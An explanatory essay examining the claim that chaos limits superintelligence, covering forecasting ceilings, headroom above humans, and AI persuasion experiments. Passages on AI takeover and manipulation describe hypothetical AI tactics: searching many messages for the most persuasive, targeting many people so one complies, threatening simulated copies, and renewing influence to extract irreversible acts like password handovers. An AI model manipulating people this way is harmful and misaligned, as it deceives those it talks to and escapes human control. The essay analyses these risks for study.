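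Another commenter thought that even an Oracle would lose little, because its owners would ask it for plans to solve their problems rather than for predictions of unpredictable things. It would come up with plans that don't rely on such predictions.

Gwern had already used hurricanes as an example. Nobody can predict months ahead where a particular hurricane will make landfall, but a government can still reduce hurricane damage by ending subsidies for coastal holiday homes decades in advance. The plan only requires knowing which coasts hurricanes hit more often, and Heninger and Johnson accept that kind of statistical prediction.

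Planning around chaos works less well when success depends on exact timing. Someone who must fix the date of a sea crossing three months ahead can find out which month is usually calm, but not which day will be. The best plan that doesn't need that forecast is to keep boats ready for several weeks and go when the weather allows, which costs more. So an agent that plans around chaos still does worse than it would with a perfect forecast, and for most goals nobody has estimated how much worse.

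### Omniscience and headroom

Heninger and Johnson deny in their title that a superintelligence would be omniscient, but in their first paragraph they question whether there is ample headroom above humans. One commenter, who agreed with the title but still thought there was ample headroom, objected that these are different claims.

The commenter's example was an AI that imitates 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious humans, working together at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies to control. In a year, those minds would do as much thinking as today's eight billion people would in about 125,000 years. They couldn't predict a pinball's path past its prediction horizon any better than a single physicist with the same instruments could. But they would have an enormous lead at any task where more thinking or more labor helps.

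*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument based on hardware. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a human. It could also copy itself and work without sleep. These are estimates of what physics permits rather than measurements of any existing system, but none of these advantages depends on predicting further into the future.

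The essay adds that strong superiority in only one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example. They are an imperfect example, since smallpox and many local allies also helped them.

An older article, The Conversation's *Will AI take over?*, conflates omniscience with headroom. It argues that the universe is unpredictable beyond a certain level of detail, so a growing intelligence's predictions must eventually stop improving. The article concludes that the AI would then stop becoming more intelligent, so there is no risk of a runaway AI. For example, it says an AI won't be able to outsmart humans with extremely accurate long-range weather forecasts.

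Chaos probably does prevent an AI from making some forecasts, but humans can't make them either, so this limit doesn't narrow the gap between them. The argument also gives no reason to think that predictions stop improving near the human level. Heninger and Johnson avoid this mistake by claiming only that some skill ceilings are low.

### How much regularity is left to find?

*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments of this kind tend to prove too much. In simplified form, the argument is that chaos is common, planning requires prediction, and chaotic systems are unpredictable, so planning is possible only to a limited extent and superintelligence is impossible. The same reasoning would show that humans are impossible, yet humans exist and make plans that succeed.

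A defender could answer that humans succeeded by exploiting the regular parts of the world and have now found nearly all of them, which would leave a superintelligence little but chaos to work with. The essay argues that this would be very hard to show. The defender's argument would have to allow for the progress that humans are still expected to make. It would also have to rule out every way of routing around a chaotic system or altering it, including feedback control. Without such an argument, we can only guess how much regularity remains, and according to the essay, there is no principled reason to be confident that little does.

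Heninger and Johnson never said that superintelligence was impossible, so the simplified argument isn't theirs. They also don't think humans have found nearly everything, and in their introductory essay they call it "a bit suspicious" to assume that humans are close to the maximum possible intelligence. Writing for AI Impacts, they say humans are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. The objection does work against anyone who argues that chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level at everything.

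There is also some direct evidence that regularities are left to find, even within chaos. The neural networks that Gilpin tested predicted chaotic systems for much longer than forecasters in 1991 were aiming for. We can't infer from this how many regularities are left to find in medicine, engineering or politics, but it is some evidence against the idea that humans had already found them all.

### Does an AI need to beat physics or only humans?

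AI Impacts points out that computers have been better at chess than the best human since 1997, so chess has plenty of headroom above human skill. Heninger and Johnson care how much headroom there is in other areas because it matters for AI takeover scenarios. If humans, perhaps with help from narrow AI, were already close to the ceiling on many skills, a superintelligence might not have much of an advantage over them.

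They also ask how steeply skill rises with intelligence below the ceiling. A task can have a high ceiling, yet each increase in intelligence can add so little skill that getting closer to the ceiling is hardly worthwhile. They think this steepness matters for how quickly AI systems would pull ahead of humans, and for what to expect from an AI only slightly smarter than we are.

Heninger most firmly rules out takeover plans that need a long and exact chain of events, like the one in the story of the AI in a box. He presents his other arguments as a starting point for discussion and hedges them in several places. He adds three caveats about predicting people: the relevant parts of a brain may not behave chaotically, the chaos may have stable statistics, and a person trying to predict someone else is helped by having a similar brain.

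They also discuss an argument by the computer scientist Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who think that humans aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. Barak and Edelman claim that the best possible performance takes more skill at short-term goals, where detailed prediction still works, than at long-term ones, where even the best performers rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence comes from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers, judges and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI running a company might do no better than a human chief executive with AI advisers for the short-term work.

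Heninger and Johnson think this conclusion is unlikely to be true, even though it would give their skill ceilings a practical use. They argue that chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, but doesn't necessarily reduce the skill needed for the best performance, because finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself difficult. The Swedish figures could also have a simpler explanation, which is that chief executives need other qualities, such as charisma, and companies accept somewhat less intelligence to get them. Heninger and Johnson conclude that the gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than one would expect, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it to be close to zero.

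A small advantage in each round can still decide a contest with many rounds. Suppose chaos limits the better side in some kind of conflict to a 55 percent chance of winning each round. If the rounds are independent, that side wins a best-of-101 match about 84 percent of the time and a best-of-1,001 match about 99.9 percent of the time. But if losing a single round finishes a side, a low limit on the better side's chance of winning would protect the weaker side.

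One commenter under the pinball post drew a much stronger conclusion than Heninger and Johnson, that "most AGI doom scenario are wrong". The commenter argued that the precision of its measurements limits how useful an intelligence can be. An AI that had read everything written about some food and some disease might narrow the estimated risk from 30–70 percent to 56–68 percent, but no further without new measurements. The commenter concluded that an AI couldn't build a dangerous weapon without getting the necessary information and equipment, and that humans could control it by controlling its access to both.

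The reply was that an AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". If the best human pinball player never got tired, distracted or ill, that player would win almost every competition without getting any better at prediction. A second objection was that limited performance on some tasks does not imply safety from most disasters. Thought alone can achieve a great deal, since humans designed an mRNA vaccine in two days, although testing and manufacturing it took far longer.

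The first commenter then weakened the claim, saying only that computation would not be enough without a lot of laboratory experiments. This is reasonable, but it isn't about chaos, because a lack of data would also hold back an AI in a perfectly regular world. The remedy is to run the experiments.

The first commenter also said that in Go, even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. The person replying agreed that this might be true, but said that people who aren't worried about AI are giving it as many advantages as they can. gwern added that MuZero, a Go-playing AI, can beat professionals even though it often can't tell from a position in a professional game who will win.

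### AI against professional forecasters

Forecasting tournaments are a closer test of Heninger and Johnson's question than Go is, because the events are real and the forecasters can't steer them. If an AI system clearly loses to professional forecasters, it must be below the limit on how well those events can be predicted, because the professionals made better forecasts.

A tie would be harder to interpret. It could mean that both sides had reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or that the AI systems happened to be passing the human level as they improved. One or two close results would not be enough to tell which.

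If AI systems kept improving at other tasks for several years and still only tied with the professionals in later tournaments, that would be good evidence of a low ceiling on this kind of forecasting. A large AI lead would mean that the professionals had been well below the ceiling. Either result would be an average over many questions, and questions can be hard for reasons other than chaos, such as when the relevant facts are secret or nobody has yet decided what to do.

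## Whether manipulating people requires predicting them

Heninger and Johnson's main example of an important unpredictable system is the human brain. They reason that if even a superintelligence can't always predict how someone will respond to what it shows or tells them, it will have a harder time gaining precise, long-term control over that person.

### Chaos in the brain

Two experiments described by AI Impacts give the clearest evidence of chaos in nervous systems. In one, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and humans. Below 9 flashes a second, the neurons respond to every flash the same way. Above 9, they haven't finished responding to one flash when the next arrives, so their responses alternate between two patterns. Above 12, the sequence repeats only every four flashes, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. This repeated doubling of the period is a classic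 route to chaos, so the irregular firing probably isn't just noise.

The other experiment recorded activity in the olfactory bulb of rabbits, a part of the brain that processes smells. In a healthy brain, its neurons normally fire chaotically, but when a rabbit detects a smell it has learned, the firing becomes periodic. Each learned smell has its own rhythm, which seems to follow one of the unstable periodic orbits within the chaos. A familiar signal from outside can therefore replace the chaos with regular firing, which counts against inferring from chaos in the brain that outsiders can't steer it.

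The evidence for the brain as a whole is less clear. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings from the scalp show chaos or noise, except during epileptic seizures, when the activity is clearly chaotic. According to Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos*, neuroscientists are gradually accepting that chaos may be important in the brain.

Errors grow quickly wherever neurons are chaotic. Uncertainty doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds in connected neurons from guinea pigs, and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds during a seizure. Heninger and Johnson say the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. On AI Impacts' page about AI safety arguments, they conclude that even the most accurate copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second.

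This confuses the Lyapunov time with the prediction horizon. An error of one part in a million has to double about 20 times before it makes the forecast useless. That takes 6 to 10 seconds at the seizure rate and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea pig rate. Both horizons are still far too short for simulating a conversation in advance.

### Does the noise average out?

Chaotic neurons don't necessarily make a person's behaviour unpredictable. The atoms in a computer chip jostle randomly, but this doesn't affect the program because engineers make each bit reliably 0 or 1. The brain might also have a scale, between atoms and behaviour, at which most of the noise averages out. For example, if a neuron's firing depended only on averages over its many proteins, most of the atomic noise would cancel out before it could affect the firing.

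If there is a scale in the brain at which random events among atoms stop growing, there could still be chaos at larger scales, but the uncertainty it amplified would come from outside the brain, including from what the person sees and hears. A manipulator can control some of that. If there is no such scale, random events among atoms can grow until they change what someone does. The brain then fails Heninger and Johnson's condition for control, because no outside signal can reach those atoms.

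AI Impacts concedes that an unbroken chain of amplification from atoms to behaviour is hard to show. Heninger and Johnson found that both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour seem possible at every scale they looked at. Some birds appear to sense the Earth's magnetic field through a quantum effect in their eyes, but Heninger and Johnson know of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain. They think the chain probably exists for at least some important part of the brain in some circumstances.

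Later on the same page, they make the stronger claim that the brain has no inherently non-chaotic intermediate scale and that nobody could completely predict or control it. Their evidence supports only the cautious version. Even if the chain were unbroken in one part of the brain, we still wouldn't know which behaviours depend on it. For example, atomic noise might affect when someone blinks but not whether they trust their doctor.

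### Searching for the perfect message

Heninger and Johnson's argument about manipulation mostly concerns whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. AI Impacts describes how a superintelligence might emulate its target, try many messages on the emulation, and send the real person whichever worked best. If the emulation stops behaving like the person within seconds, a message that works on the emulation may fail on the person. Heninger and Johnson infer that this kind of persuasion is impossible if whole brain emulation is. They also think it less likely that a carefully designed image or text could trigger an exact response in someone.

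A manipulator rarely needs to predict someone's exact response. An AI could run an emulation of the person a thousand times from slightly different starting states and count how often the emulated person agrees to each message. Heninger and Johnson allow that statistical predictions like this might be possible, but warn that the possible behaviours could cover an enormous range and that the odds could change chaotically. The wide range is a much smaller problem if the AI only wants to know whether someone will agree, rather than exactly what they will say.

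To influence people, an AI only needs to change how likely they are to do something. Suppose a message persuades just one person in 20 to do what the AI wants, and nobody can predict which one. If the AI tries it on 50 people and their decisions are independent, it has a 92 percent chance of persuading at least one, though any of them could report the AI. Chaos therefore protects a group much less than it protects any particular member.

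Heninger and Johnson also doubt a threat discussed on LessWrong, in which an AI claims to be simulating many copies of its listener and says it will torture them unless the listener obeys. The listener can't be sure they aren't one of the copies. Heninger and Johnson object that the AI would need to make copies good enough to create that doubt. Chaos is less of an obstacle here than it is to prediction, because a copy could diverge from the original after a second and still believe it was the original.

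### Manipulation without emulation

A commenter on LessWrong objected that humans are already "very hackable and easy to manipulate", and that the people who manipulate them are nowhere near superintelligent. Con artists and cult leaders manipulate people without simulating their neurons. Their success shows that a great deal of harmful influence doesn't require precise control of a person, though it doesn't refute the claim that such control is impossible.

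Heninger and Johnson partly agree. They say the best way to predict other people now is to imagine yourself in their position, and that the rules of thumb people learn this way may be as good as predictions get. If so, they suggest, people would be harder to manipulate. However, an AI could learn such rules from far more conversations than any human has had, and could test them as it went.

They suggested looking at the strongest brainwashing that humans can perform on each other, which they called an obvious check, but said they hadn't done it. They guessed that the limit on manipulation is fairly low and that emulating the target isn't the way to reach it. The check would have been useful, but it could only have shown that the limit is at least as high as the best humans have reached. Finding out whether it is higher would require testing a persuader that might be better than any human.

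Another LessWrong commenter partly defended Heninger and Johnson, arguing that if chaos in a person's mind means an AI has to keep intervening to maintain its influence, then "a nature retreat is enough to clear their mind". The commenter called this condition "a big if". A retreat would help someone who could get away, but an AI that people talk to every day can keep renewing its influence. Some actions, such as handing over a password, also can't be undone once the influence wears off.

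### What the persuasion experiments found

If persuasion depended on predicting the individual, giving an AI information about its target should help a lot. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this, among other things, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. Control groups had no persuasive conversation.

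The researchers tried to personalise persuasion by giving the models each participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, and by training models on data that included participants' demographics and politics. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

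Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a crude version of the search for the perfect message. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3 for the open-source models, but only about 0.6 points for the more advanced commercial ones. So searching for a better message can work without a simulated brain, although the gains here were modest.

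The other evidence on personalisation is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 short online debates with 900 people. Participants debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents were given the participant's age, gender, politics and other basic details. The odds that participants would move towards their opponent's side were 81 percent higher with GPT-4 that had those details than with a human who didn't.

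In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues withdrew the original *Nature Human Behaviour* article's claim that personalised GPT-4 also did significantly better than GPT-4 without the personal details, because it rested on a calculation error. The estimated advantage is 48.7 percent higher odds, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 percent, so the study doesn't show whether the personal details helped.

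An earlier paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to people's personalities and politics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting. The *Science* experiments are by far the largest of these, and they suggest that personalisation helps slightly. None of the experiments gave a model anything like a detailed record of someone's life, which might help more than a few survey answers.

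There is clearer evidence that persuasion can improve beyond the human level. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual humans was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

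The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. These results support Heninger and Johnson's guess that emulation isn't the way to become a better persuader, but they count against the idea that the best humans are already as persuasive as possible.

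Five to ten months later, among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. This fits the commenter's idea that influence wears off without further contact, but it isn't evidence of chaos, because people would forget arguments and hear new ones even if their brains weren't chaotic.

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, people who had the persuasive conversation were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those who chatted about something neutral. The models that changed people's opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already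 sympathised. Signing a petition takes very little effort, so it is unclear how far this extends to actions with serious consequences.

All these experiments measure average changes across many people, whereas Heninger and Johnson's claim concerns precise, long-term control of one person. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest didn't move. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. That is a large advantage in an election, but an AI that needed one particular opponent to change sides would have failed about half the time.

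### Does chaos make AGI harder to build?

Some researchers use whole brain emulation as an upper limit on how hard it could be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human mind can, because a complete working model of a brain should be able to do whatever the brain does. Heninger and Johnson separately claim that this limit is higher if chaos makes emulation harder.

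The computing power required depends on how detailed the emulation has to be. AI Impacts collected estimates of 10¹² to 10¹⁷ calculations a second for a simple model of neurons and their connections. A model that includes proteins would take about 10²¹, and one that follows the random motion of molecules would take 10⁴³. If neurons amplify differences between their proteins, a model of neurons alone will miss the effects of those differences, and the emulation will have to include the proteins.

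Heninger and Johnson also point to *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. Scientists have known since 1986 how those neurons connect, but when the two wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm. They acknowledge that this was partly due to a lack of funding. In a later post, *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, Heninger wrote that whole brain emulation "seems impossible" on a classical computer and that AGI is "extraordinarily difficult or impossible".

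The argument has two gaps. First, the difficulty of emulating a brain is only an upper limit on the difficulty of AGI, so raising it doesn't make AGI harder, because there may be easier ways to build it. The systems that beat the debaters, for example, didn't emulate anyone's brain. Second, an emulation can be useless for predicting a particular person and still be intelligent. A simulated physicist whose thoughts diverged from the original's after a second could still do physics, just as a weather model produces realistic storms on the wrong dates.

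In reply to the second point, Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos may be essential to some of what brains do. They say evolution would probably have removed more of it if it were useless. A commenter on LessWrong answered that a random number generator could fill any useful role for chaos, since chaos has no predictable benefits beyond those of randomness. The commenter argued that people invent rockets because their brains can learn regularities, and that a computer program could work on the same principles.

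In the later post, Heninger denied that a complicated deterministic system plus a simple random number generator could be a good model of a human. In the comments, he compared the brain to a quantum computer, which can run some algorithms that an ordinary computer can only imitate with an enormous amount of computation. A commenter replied that mathematicians knew how to factor large numbers slowly long before anyone had a quantum computer to do it quickly, whereas nobody has a slow algorithm for superintelligence that only needs better hardware, so the algorithm is missing. Heninger answered that the hardware is missing too. Another commenter said his case would be stronger if he could name something that brains do when they learn rocket engineering and that a digital computer would struggle to copy.

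The random-number objection is slightly too strong. If the rabbit's olfactory bulb stores smells as orbits within its chaos, that chaos has a useful structure that random numbers lack. But a computer can also run chaotic equations, and Heninger accepts that it can approximate simple chaotic systems. He expects the brain to depend on quantum effects that a classical computer can't easily model, but he and Johnson found no evidence of such effects in human brains.
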